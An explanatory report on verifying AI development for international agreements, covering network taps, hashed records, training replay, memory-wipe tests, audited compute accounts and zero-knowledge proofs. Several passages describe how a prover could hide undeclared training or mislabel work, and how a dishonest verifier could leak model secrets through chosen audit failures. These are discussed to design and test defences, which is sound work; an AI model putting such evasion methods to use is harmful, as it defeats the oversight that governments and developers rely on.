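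The verifier could also misuse the hashes to recover the tokens. If each hash covered only one token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up which one matched. Hashing 100 packets together would make this guessing infeasible.

Storage seems manageable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips would send out at most 1,260 PB of text and formatting a year. Storing that would take 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data center that size. Most of the data is formatting repeated around each token, so an efficient system would need much less storage.

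### Why training is harder to cover

All these estimates are for inference. When a model answers questions, a few hundred chips can work as an isolated group that sends out little except text. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a group of 256 Nvidia chips serving customers would send out about 0.77 billion bits per second. In a large training run, a group of that size must exchange gradients with other groups, over links that can carry up to 204,800 billion bits per second. A tap that recorded everything on those links would need about 266,000 times the capacity of a tap for the inference group.

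One option is to treat the whole training cluster as a single isolated area, so that gradients never cross a tap and the taps fingerprint only what enters and leaves, such as the training data and the finished model. But the parties then have to isolate a much larger area. If the checkpoints stay inside it, the verifier also has to trust the prover's claim that a hash belongs to a checkpoint the cluster actually saved. Taps on the storage network could fingerprint the checkpoints as the cluster saves them, much as Shavit's chips would log their own weights.

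The other option is to tap the links between groups and record a random sample. Cankaya would put a splitter on every fiber and connect the recording equipment to one randomly chosen fiber at a time. Recording 0.01% of the capacity would produce about 20 billion bits per second, which he thinks one moderately priced processor could handle. The prover would label each gradient with its training step and layer, so the auditing environment could replay that part of the run and compare the result with the recording.

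This could also expose undeclared training. If 1% of the gradient traffic came from a hidden run, 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including some of it. The prover might try to disguise the hidden gradients with false labels, but replaying the declared step would not reproduce them.

Hashes are less useful for gradients. There are far too many gradients to store, so the prover would have to recreate a sampled one bit for bit to match its hash, which Cankaya considers possible but speculative. The taps could store the samples themselves instead of hashes, but then a device that the verifier relies on would hold some of the prover's most sensitive data.

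The cables are another obstacle because a splitter would take 5% or 10% of the light, and many fast links have little light to spare. Even a small loss would probably cause more connection failures, and a brief failure can interrupt an entire training run. The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating whether splitters can work at these speeds.

Inside a rack, chips often communicate over copper cables, which splitters can't tap. Tapping copper would require help from the companies that make the networking chips, and Cankaya expects that manufacturing couldn't begin for at least a year. In Google's data centers, a single group can contain more than 9,000 chips. Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place within one group without its traffic crossing a tap between groups.

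Training across several data centers adds long cables that are hard to guard. A reader of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* on LessWrong asked whether the design would forbid multi-site training. Cankaya replied that the parties could isolate each site and sample the links between them, but he expects future clusters to be large enough to make this unnecessary. The design would be safer if an agreement required these measures, since a developer might spread out a run to make it harder to monitor.

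Even with good records, the auditing environment may be too small to replay much training. Cankaya suggests that it could fit in as few as three server racks. The racks would all repeat the same work, so three would be no faster than one. A rack with 72 chips would be about as slow as the 64-chip facility in the earlier example, which needed hours for each step of a run on 20,000 chips. At that speed, replaying 300 single steps would take about a month.

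### Cost and time to deploy

Cankaya wants a system that works with existing AI chips, because replacing them would take years. The parties should be able to install it within weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already know how to make in quantity. It should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He thinks preventing a catastrophe would justify spending much more, but doubts that governments and companies would accept the higher cost.

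The estimates for the separate parts are encouraging. The tap estimates are shares of the whole data center's cost, and the last estimate is a share of the monitored cluster's cost.

| Equipment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Taps at the edge of the data center | About 0.01%, even with 100 times the expected traffic |
| Taps on the storage network | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Taps on fiber links between chips | 0.2% to 1.5% |
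| Protection against hidden signals | Less than 1%, materials only |

The last row comes from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which combines cheap enclosures, sensors, radio jamming and unannounced inspections. The highest figures add up to roughly 3%, which is well within the 10% limit but above the 1% target. That total doesn't include guards, inspectors or the auditing environment. Three racks of 72 chips each would add only about 0.1% to the chips in a data center with 200,000, but would be a much larger burden on a small site.

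The schedule looks less realistic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to develop a demonstration version of the tap. Specialists would then have to attack it, and manufacturers would have to produce it. Cankaya also notes that nobody has yet built a fixed-circuit version of the part that overwrites packet fields. Such a version would be harder to hack than a programmable one. Installing finished taps at the edge of a data center might take only weeks or months. For training, his estimate for copper cables already exceeds the limit.

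### Power, installation, sites and leakage

A computer in the auditing environment can send signals by varying how much power it draws, and Cankaya considers power lines one of the most serious routes for hidden signals. Secure facilities already use special filters to block such signals, but manufacturers make these filters in small numbers and largely by hand. The draft does not settle how to power the auditing environment safely.

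He thinks keeping hidden signals below about a thousand bits per second would be enough for the prover's main cluster. The auditing environment needs a much stricter limit because the verifier's computers handle the prover's weights and data there. He warns that leaking even a few bits could matter.

He also asks how the parties can install their equipment without giving anyone a chance to tamper with it. A related problem is that all the clusters depend on the device that has to send the inputs into the environment before a splitter can copy them.

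If every data center has its own auditing environment, confidential records never have to leave the building, but the prover has more places to guard against leaks. A few shared environments would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its records to them securely. If an agreement covers only the largest training runs, few data centers would need an environment, so putting one in each seems the better choice.

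The hardest question may be how much leakage to allow through failed audits. The verifier's cluster could deliberately disagree with the others whenever it finds, for example, a particular feature in the design of the prover's model. No verdict would then come out, and the verifier would infer that the model has that feature. Cankaya counts this as one leaked bit per failure and suggests a limit on failures, above which the parties would become suspicious.

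The leak could be larger than that, because the cluster can also choose which audits to disrupt. If it disrupts ten out of 1,000, the number of possible patterns is

C(1,000, 10) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³

and the choice of one pattern can carry about 78 bits. Releasing one combined verdict for every 100 audits would reduce this to ten bits at most. But then a single honest fault would hold up the verdict on 100 audits, and the parties would have to find out which one had failed without revealing that to the verifier.

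## Test installations by Amodo and Lucid

By August 2026, two companies, Amodo Design and Lucid Computing, had announced test installations for parts of a system like Cankaya's. Amodo is the engineering company that is also studying optical splitters. Lucid is a startup with about 50 people, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). Nearly everything public about the installations comes from the companies themselves, and neither has announced a replay of training. Amodo's system repeats inference, and Lucid's first setup doesn't repeat any work, so for now the trials can only test equipment and procedures that training replay would share with other methods.

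### Amodo's rack of H200s

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The taps record traffic, and DiFR checks the tokens a model produced against a rerun of the same work. Amodo doesn't mention a start date, a partner, a funder or any results.

It lists three examples of claims that developers might one day prove: that certain chips do only inference, that the model being run is one that passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Training replay is meant for the third. DiFR can't check that claim because it needs generated text to compare, although it might help check the text a model writes during reinforcement learning.

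The pilot could still show whether a verifier can match tapped traffic to the prover's stored records, move those records into a separate cluster, and get a verdict out, all of which a training replay also requires. But a replay also needs checkpoints, optimizer states, and gradients summed across many chips, and a rack that only runs inference produces none of these.

### Hashing a fast cable

Amodo has published more about the separate parts. For Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, its engineers tested whether an ordinary server could hash everything on a cable that carries 400 billion bits per second, one of the usual speeds for links between racks. Such a cable can carry 595 million of the smallest packets every second, so short hashes would soon match by accident. If a hash can take N different values, the first accidental match comes on average after

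√(πN/2)

hashes. With 64-bit hashes, that is about nine seconds of traffic. With 128-bit hashes, it is more than 1,200 years.

The server had 32 processor cores. When the data were already in its memory, the fastest hash function handled 400 billion bits per second at every packet size. Hashing packets as they arrived over a cable was harder.

| Packet size | Hash functions that kept up |
|---|---|
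| 64 bytes | None |
| 512 bytes | None |
| 1,500 bytes | All except BLAKE3 |
| 4,096 bytes | All except BLAKE3 |
| 9,000 bytes | All |

Amodo also tried a programmable network card from Nvidia, which would take up less space than a server. It reached only 162 billion bits per second, because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice.

AI data centers often use packets of up to 9,000 bytes, so these results are fairly encouraging. But the traffic was artificial, and a hostile prover could overload the tap with floods of small packets, so the tap would have to block anything it couldn't hash.

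A more serious problem is that the faster hash functions, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. In Cankaya's design, the prover has to recalculate the tap's hashes, so it would need the key. But anyone with the key for AES-GMAC can easily construct different data with the same hash, which would let the prover replace its records later. SipHash isn't designed to withstand an attacker who has the key. BLAKE3 needs no key, but it kept up only with the largest packets. Amodo expects to need a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and it plans to try FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure for one task.

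### Proving that memory is empty

A tap can't reveal what the computers already contained when it started recording. For example, a prover might keep an undeclared model in memory and train it between declared jobs. If the verifier could make the prover erase everything first, the taps would record anything that entered afterwards.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to verify, without trusting the prover's hardware, that its memory has been wiped. The verifier sends a short seed, and the prover's machines use it to calculate values that fill all of their memory. The verifier then asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows just enough time to look them up. If the prover kept something else in some of that memory, it has to recalculate the missing values and answers too late.

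Recalculating takes long because each value depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ∘ L(p₁) ∘ … ∘ L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the value calculated at point n, p₁ to pₖ are the earlier points it depends on, H is a hash function, and ∘ joins strings. The server's main processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond that Amodo assumes for a reply. The verifier therefore asks only for values that take at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild.

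Most of the calculated values are intermediate steps that the machine discards, so a wipe takes far more hashing than it would if every value were kept. Amodo calculated that filling 130 GiB as a single structure would take about 61 hours. Its engineers then split the memory into chunks and filled these in parallel. From tests on H200 hardware, they estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. Amodo corrected an earlier version of its results that had left out part of the security requirement, so an outside check of the new figures would be useful.

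Disks are much slower to fill. A 1 TB disk with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second averaged only about 160 MB per second and took an hour and a half to fill. Amodo estimates that a GB200 system with 15 TB of disk space could take more than 24 hours. The prover also has to fill all its devices at the same time, since it could otherwise move hidden data from one to another.

If a training run stopped once a week for a wipe, a 43-minute wipe would take up 0.4% of the time and a 24-hour wipe would take up 14%. A developer would therefore want to keep its disks outside the area it has to wipe, with a tap between the two. Amodo plans to look into such layouts.

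Some memory will always remain unwiped, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe. Amodo thinks it can get this below 1 GiB per machine. But if every tray kept 1 GiB, about 520 trays could together store the 280-billion-weight model in Shavit's example. An agreement covering large clusters would need a much lower limit, or some way to inspect the unwiped memory.

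### Lucid's testbed and its attackers

Lucid Computing is installing its equipment at an unnamed government-funded research institute in Europe. The project will run for 18 months on two servers with eight H100s each, alongside the institute's normal work. Lucid builds the system and repairs its faults, while the institute decides how to attack it, according to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance. Before testing starts, the two sides agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures as well as successes.

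The first setup tests claims about where the chips are, what they are used for, and which model they have loaded. A small added computer, which starts before the server does, checks the location by confirming the server's identity. Another device checks how the chips are used by comparing the operator's list of jobs with measurements of power and network traffic. Lucid identifies the model using *trusted execution environments*, protected parts of a chip that can sign a statement about the software they are running.

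The attackers will try to replace firmware, forge these signed statements, falsify power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the equipment. Lucid aims for the system to detect when someone moves the chips without permission or when traffic exceeds an agreed limit, and to estimate computing work from power use to within 10% of measured H100 benchmarks. Lucid also wants to fix every serious security flaw that the attackers find.

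The 10% target would be too loose for a large cluster if there were no other checks on the work. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 10% error equals the output of 10,000 chips, while the training run in Shavit's worked example used only 314 chips for a year.

This setup can't support training replay as it stands. Lucid records measurements of the network traffic but doesn't keep the traffic itself, so a verifier would have no contents to check a replay against. Trusted execution environments are also a weak basis for an agreement between rivals, because the rivals would have to trust the company that designed the chip.

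Lucid intends to build complete trial versions of a replay system for its partners' attackers to test. It gives no date and doesn't say whether the first version would cover training. It acknowledges that the project's 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody knows how to extend the system to 100,000 chips, and that the result won't be good enough for a treaty.

Lucid Computing also cites Amodo's assessment of the field. Amodo sees good progress on the algorithms for repeating work, but judges that four other parts are behind schedule: securing the computers that do the replay, reporting results, making sure that taps are correctly installed, and physical security. Attack tests on replay systems had not started. Amodo works in the field it is assessing, but its opinion is more believable because it is unflattering.

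Lucid offers researchers free space in a data center in Sunnyvale, California, to test their own equipment if they agree to publish their findings. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the space has one cabinet, and Lucid doesn't guarantee any AI chips. The space is therefore more suitable for testing cables, power sensors and access controls than for testing replay.

Neither company seems to have published results from its installation yet. When Lucid described its testbed, it was still asking developers and governments which claims to attack first, so the main tests had probably not begun.

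### Why the trials begin with inference

The two companies' choices fit what other researchers have recommended. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. About 40 people there mostly agreed on the smallest system worth building, which has the same main parts as Cankaya's design for MIRI.

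The participants also thought small demonstrations with ordinary parts could be fairly representative of what a treaty would need. They discussed a conflict between taps, which have to record traffic, and the strictest security rules, which may require that traffic to be encrypted. They disagreed on how much a working system would change leaders' decisions. Some argued that it would remove the main excuse for racing, while others expected governments to keep racing because they think the benefits outweigh the risks.

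In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a second workshop, held by the AI safety organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. According to the organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), much of the discussion concerned ways to prove which version of a model is running. This seems feasible with current methods, and companies have their own reasons to want it, such as detecting employees who tamper with a model. Anthropic has publicly promised a prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights. The organizers mention evidence about training as a direction for future research.

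Starting with inference also makes sense because a single rack can run a realistic inference service but can't reproduce the conditions of a large training run. Commercial demand may not fund the later work on training, since customers have reason to pay for proof that they are getting the right model but much less reason to pay for a replay of how it was trained. Governments or charities will probably have to fund that work. Participants at the Berkeley workshop already considered the field short of money and people.

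*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes an experiment that included real training but measured network traffic instead of repeating the work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned language models on two connected machines with two A100s each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the machines, while inference stayed below 1 MB per second once the model had loaded. Training with DiLoCo, which reduces communication between sites, cut the total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but even that would take more than a day to send at 1 MB per second. A limit on traffic might therefore help to enforce a ban on training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Amodo has built a prototype limiter for single trays.

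### The trials still missing

A replayed training run on one rack would test whether the parts of training-replay verification work together when the run is honest. Researchers have tested exact arithmetic, hashed records, taps and tolerances separately, and Gensyn has released a tool for replaying Open-1B. But none of these projects had a verifier collect hashes through a tap during training, choose segments afterwards, have them replayed on an isolated cluster, and receive only a verdict.

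Amodo could probably do this with a rack like the one it has, by training a model with a few billion weights on some of the chips and replaying segments on the others. The run should include normal disruptions, such as a failed chip, a restart and a software update. If 3,000 honest segments all passed, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 honest segments fail. With ten steps per segment and 4 seconds per step, replaying them would take about 33 hours on as many chips as the original run used, so computing time is not an obstacle.

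**Repeating the same run under attack** would show whether somebody who knows the system can cheat it. Lucid's arrangement with its host institute is a good model, because the attackers choose their own methods and the builders can't suppress the results. For training, the attackers should be free to attach part of a forbidden run to a permitted one, write code that overwrites the weights, add small changes below the tolerance, and send false traffic to the tap. The verifiers shouldn't know which runs are false, or whether any are. Otherwise they might investigate every small mismatch more carefully than real inspectors would.

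A second team should play a dishonest verifier and try to get the model's weights or design out of the replay cluster. Developers and governments will worry about such leaks at least as much as about undetected cheating. If both teams fail, a state's intelligence service might still succeed, but a success by either team would be very informative.

**A full cluster at a willing developer.** This installation would test whether the system works on thousands of chips without making training much slower or less reliable. A rack is too small to test this, because many of the hard problems appear only at scale, including gradients that cross many links, frequent hardware failures, checkpoints of many terabytes, and kernels the developer wants to keep secret.

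The approach in Amodo's hashing experiments would need a server about 9 cm high for every link. If a cluster had 20,000 chips with one 400-gigabit link each, the hashing servers alone would fill about 950 racks. The verifier would have to use smaller devices or record only a random sample of the links. Cankaya expects that taps inside a data center would have to be introduced in phases, so a developer might start with the storage network and add links between chips later.

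It is not clear who would volunteer to host a test installation, and neither Amodo nor Lucid has named a frontier developer as a host. According to Amodo Design, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. But supporting research is much easier than letting outsiders attach equipment to a training cluster.

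A joint exercise by two governments would test whether each would accept the other's equipment and a verdict that goes against it. Amodo mentions a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The experiment helped the two governments agree in 1990 on how to verify a treaty they had signed in 1974.

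An AI version could begin with an agreed rule. An essay in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, suggests a demanding rule that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. Each government could then train a small model that contains no secrets, with the other's taps in place, and both could replay parts of the run on their own computers. A few planted errors would let them practise investigating a mismatch before a real accusation depends on the result.

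*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) offers a starting point for planning such an exercise. It draws on past cooperation and considers how to turn broad goals into specific claims that a verifier can check. It discusses three approaches that could complement each other, based on oversight, proofs, and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that these approaches differ in maturity and need more testing, as well as talks with public authorities and companies.

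Several of the 12 authors are Chinese, including Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, which matters because the Berkeley participants had found essentially no researchers in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. The paper discusses how China and the United States could develop verification technology that both trust, which may be more acceptable to China than adopting a finished American system. Free Times reports that China is sceptical of Western verification technology, and connects this with a 2025 dispute over American lawmakers' proposals to track AI chips and disable them remotely.

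The governments could hold a small exercise soon after the first successful replay on one rack, without waiting for a full-cluster trial. That would give engineers on both sides time to object to a design while it is still easy to change.

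## What to build first if an agreement comes soon

Governments may want to check compliance with an AI agreement before training replay is ready. Researchers disagree about what to build for that case, partly because they expect different rules and deadlines.

### Deadlines and development times

The pressure comes from *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and may speed up the development of their successors. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow down, or "pace", this work, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In September, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November.

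Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated differ by years. The Institute for Progress cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put it at 2028. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, based on a simple model. There is little evidence that partial automation has already sped up progress. As of August 2026, tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration.

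The table compares these dates with researchers' estimates of development time, assuming serious work starts in January 2027. The estimates for replay, its secure facility and limits on chip connections come from Scher and Thiergart, and the estimate for the tap comes from Cankaya and colleagues. The other two come from the research agenda in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang.

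| Year | Forecast or event | What could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | New US Congress | Demonstration of a network tap (a few months) |
| 2028 | Company leaders' date for full automation | Limits on connections between chips (1–2 years); replay and a secure place for it, on the fastest estimates (1 year each) |
| 2030 | None | Cryptographic proof of training, as a proof of concept (36 months) |
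| 2032 | METR's date for over 99% of tasks | Replay, on the slowest estimate (5 years) |
| 2033–2037 | None | Secure place, on the slowest estimate (6 years); new chips built for verification (6–10 years) |

An agreement would have to begin with simple equipment and inspectors if the company leaders are right, but there may be time for most of the list if METR's model is more accurate.

An agreement could also come later than either date, or never. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* notes that President Trump strongly opposes both pacing and binding AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. After the November elections the Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to pass a domestic law over his veto. A deal with China would also need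 a president who wants one.

### Early bets or many options

Cankaya argues that researchers who have little time should make some strategic bets rather than keep every option open. His own bet is on equipment that fits existing chips and records enough to identify every piece of AI work. He wants that much detail because of the rules he expects. His sample agreement would require developers to:

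- keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it;
- report each model during and after training, with hashes of its checkpoints;
- deploy only models on an approved list, even inside the company;
- prevent forbidden uses, such as covert influence campaigns.

Measuring total computing helps little in checking compliance with any of these. For example, two training runs of 10^25 FLOP can produce one model that reasons in plain English and another that reasons in numbers nobody can read. An approved model also uses about the same amount of computing whether it writes advertisements or propaganda.

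One commenter on the LessWrong version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* thought this was the right goal for later but too ambitious for now. The commenter suggested first using measurements that cloud providers already collect to sort jobs into training, inference and "potentially training", and inspecting any job in the last group.

Seferis and Fist give this some support in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They argue that cloud providers could probably detect when developers split or alter their jobs to stay below a regulatory limit. But detection works only if the provider wants to find the evasion. A government that controls the data centers could falsify the measurements before a rival saw them, so the coarse approach suits domestic regulation much better than a treaty.

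Amodo would rather have many teams design systems for different claims. It also asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can check several rules while others only work for one. In practice, this is fairly close to Cankaya's position, since Amodo is building taps and memory wipes that his design could use. The difference matters more for the expensive parts. If governments don't answer, engineers have to guess the rules, as Cankaya did in his list.

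Cankaya's work shows the risk of committing to a design early. He has since written that version 0.2 is already outdated, because he underestimated how soon cryptographic proofs might be usable and because less invasive ways of collecting evidence than taps look promising. A government that had begun building his auditing environment in the summer might have been reconsidering it by the autumn, though the taps and hashed records would have remained more useful.

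In the comments on his draft, he writes that he would rely on audits of finished models until researchers can verify training. Auditors could test whether a model has a forbidden ability, but it would be much harder for them to establish which data the developer used or whether it planted a backdoor. A critic in the same discussion expected violations to be hardest to tell from false alarms in audits of finished models.

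### Audited accounts of computing

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would begin by having AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and let outside auditors check the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes this, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how it would work.

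The company first logs all its chip time. For research jobs, the log includes the owner, chip type, code, datasets and any AI agent that started the job. For customer use, it includes the account, model and number of tokens. The company then converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and sorts the work by purpose. In one example, 64% of the computing goes to research that makes models more capable, 4% to other research, 21% to customers and 4% to classifiers that detect misuse, while 7% is idle. The company also counts some of the customers' share, 2% of the total, towards capabilities because it trains on the results.

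Finally, the company publishes a report of the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an auditor verifies them. The report also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company doesn't count as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the computing in that category were mislabelled, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including some of it (1 − 0.9^30). If 1% were mislabelled, the chance would be 26%.

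Lifland puts these accounts first for two reasons. First, a company can evade almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. If a rule delays the use of new models inside the company, for example, an auditor can confirm compliance only by knowing what all of the chips are doing. Second, delaying training runs does not stop research. Developers could keep improving their algorithms during the delay and then make a sudden jump when training resumes, or a rival could steal the improvements. A limit on research computing would slow that research too.

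Replaying large declared runs doesn't address the second problem, because research consists of many small experiments. But auditors could use a simpler form of replay to check the accounts. One of Dean and Larsen's sample log entries lists 96,000 chip-hours for a training program and its dataset. An auditor could repeat a thousandth of that job in about 96 chip-hours, check whether the results roughly agree, allowing for small rounding differences, and work out whether the whole job should have taken as long as the company claims. Replay can't show whether an experiment counts as capabilities research, though, and Dean and Larsen admit that the term is hard to define crisply. They would use both AI classifiers and people to decide.

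They also argue that the basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Two of the attacks that worry them most are moving work to another company's computers and mislabelling capabilities research. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. They reached this figure by reasoning through possible attacks and defenses, so a trial audit could change it considerably.

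Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing would cut the share of computing spent on capabilities research from 66% to 20%. If the error is a share of all the company's computing, the true figure might be 26%, still a large and obvious cut. But a company with computing power equal to a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000, enough to finish the training run in Shavit's worked example in about two days at full speed.

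The accounts are therefore most useful where companies answer to their own government. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with domestic pacing and moving to an international version as soon as feasible. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could regulate alone without necessarily losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If this is right, the first verifier could be an auditor with legal powers, and tools for mutually hostile states could come later. But the estimate is hard to test, and a government that doubts it will want evidence about China from the start.

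### Preparation with little to lose

The Institute for Progress leaves open whether pacing will be needed. It looks for measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turns out less dangerous than feared. These measures should also target only serious and irreversible harms, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, penalizing cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that somebody could easily misuse. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages.

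Several of the 23 recommendations concern verification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would set up test hardware and prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund research. The government would also use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

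By the institute's own criteria, the test hardware is an easier choice than the data center. Researchers could use it to find security flaws and test deterministic software even if there is never an agreement. A verifiable data center would cost far more, and its builders would have to choose between designs that are still changing.

The same package includes tighter controls on chip exports, meant partly to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. These controls could make China less willing to cooperate, but they may also produce useful records. On 16 November 2026 the United States issued a rule on foreign data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a license if a data center gives these companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide, and data centers are expected to answer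 questions about their customers. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up a fifth of China's AI computing power, so an agreement that covered only data centers in the two countries would miss a large part of it.

### Cryptographic proof

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a file that shows somebody carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. A prover could create these proofs on its own machines, which would remove the need for a facility where both sides replay confidential records. The obstacle has been the amount of computation. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving training would multiply the computation required by about 500,000.

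Proving inference has quickly become much faster. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model wrote an answer. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches a proof to the answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100 proved about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference over all the tests, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds at 110 tokens per second.

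Proving every answer would still take far too much computation, but a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample after the provider has committed to its answers. Proving 300 answers of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 47 minutes. Checking the proofs would take another 85 minutes on an ordinary 24-thread processor, at 17 seconds per proof.

FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks tokens deterministically. A real service that uses floating-point arithmetic or random sampling may give a different answer from the one FlashProve can prove. The provider would have to serve the provable version, or the parties would again need a tolerance for differences. The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and reveals the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither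 Anthropic nor any other developer currently plans to use it.

Training is much harder to prove than inference. It takes about three times as much arithmetic per token, so even if each operation took no longer to prove, one H100 running at FlashProve's speed would need about 19 days to prove a single training step on 60 million tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose proving only small random samples of a step.

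The method starts out much like ordinary training replay. Before the run, the trainer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, while taps hash the traffic between machines. An auditor then chooses a step and some of the numbers computed in it. The trainer repeats the step on its own chips and proves that applying the declared procedure to the hashed records produces the chosen numbers.

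The auditor would check 4,605 numbers in each large result. If 1% of them were wrong, the chance of missing all of these would be

0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20

If only 0.01% were wrong, the auditor would have just a 37% chance of finding one, so the method has the same weakness against small changes as other random checks. But it can build a limit on computing directly into the proof. Let F(t) be the total computation up to step t. Each proof adds the computation in the latest step,

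F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step

and is valid only if F(t) is no larger than the limit the trainer declared at the start.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the whole scheme would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly because training has to be bit-exact. The estimate excludes one common way of splitting matrix multiplications between chips, where existing deterministic settings reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

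The 36-month estimate looks optimistic to me. The agenda lists 13 open problems, including fast deterministic software for attention layers and a reliable way to match recorded packets to the calculations that produced them. The riskiest problem is proving how a trainer calculated the gradients. According to the agenda, nobody has done this for a network with even a million weights, and failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The first version also leaves out reinforcement learning, training at several sites and mixture-of-experts models. FlashProve works only for mixture-of-experts models, so the two projects don't yet cover the same kind of model.

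The choice between proof and a secure facility can wait a little. Both methods need deterministic training, hashed records and, at least in current designs, network taps. Governments could fund these while researchers try to prove that a small network's gradients were computed correctly. Governments should also keep some work on the facility going, because it might take six years. If they paused it and learned in 2030 that the proofs had failed, they might not have a working facility until 2036.

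### Doubts about putting technology first

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when two rival states would both hold back from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the first stage of the model, each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second, the states repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives.

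Judging by the model, domestic oversight has to come first, because a government that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that they comply. RAND recommends registers of computing, licenses, facility audits and incident reports. The company logs that Dean and Larsen propose would fit well with these measures. A state that finds openness harmful may refuse it, and its rival may then give up on restraint even if both would have preferred restraint. RAND therefore suggests that states consider helping a rival build the capacity to oversee its own companies.

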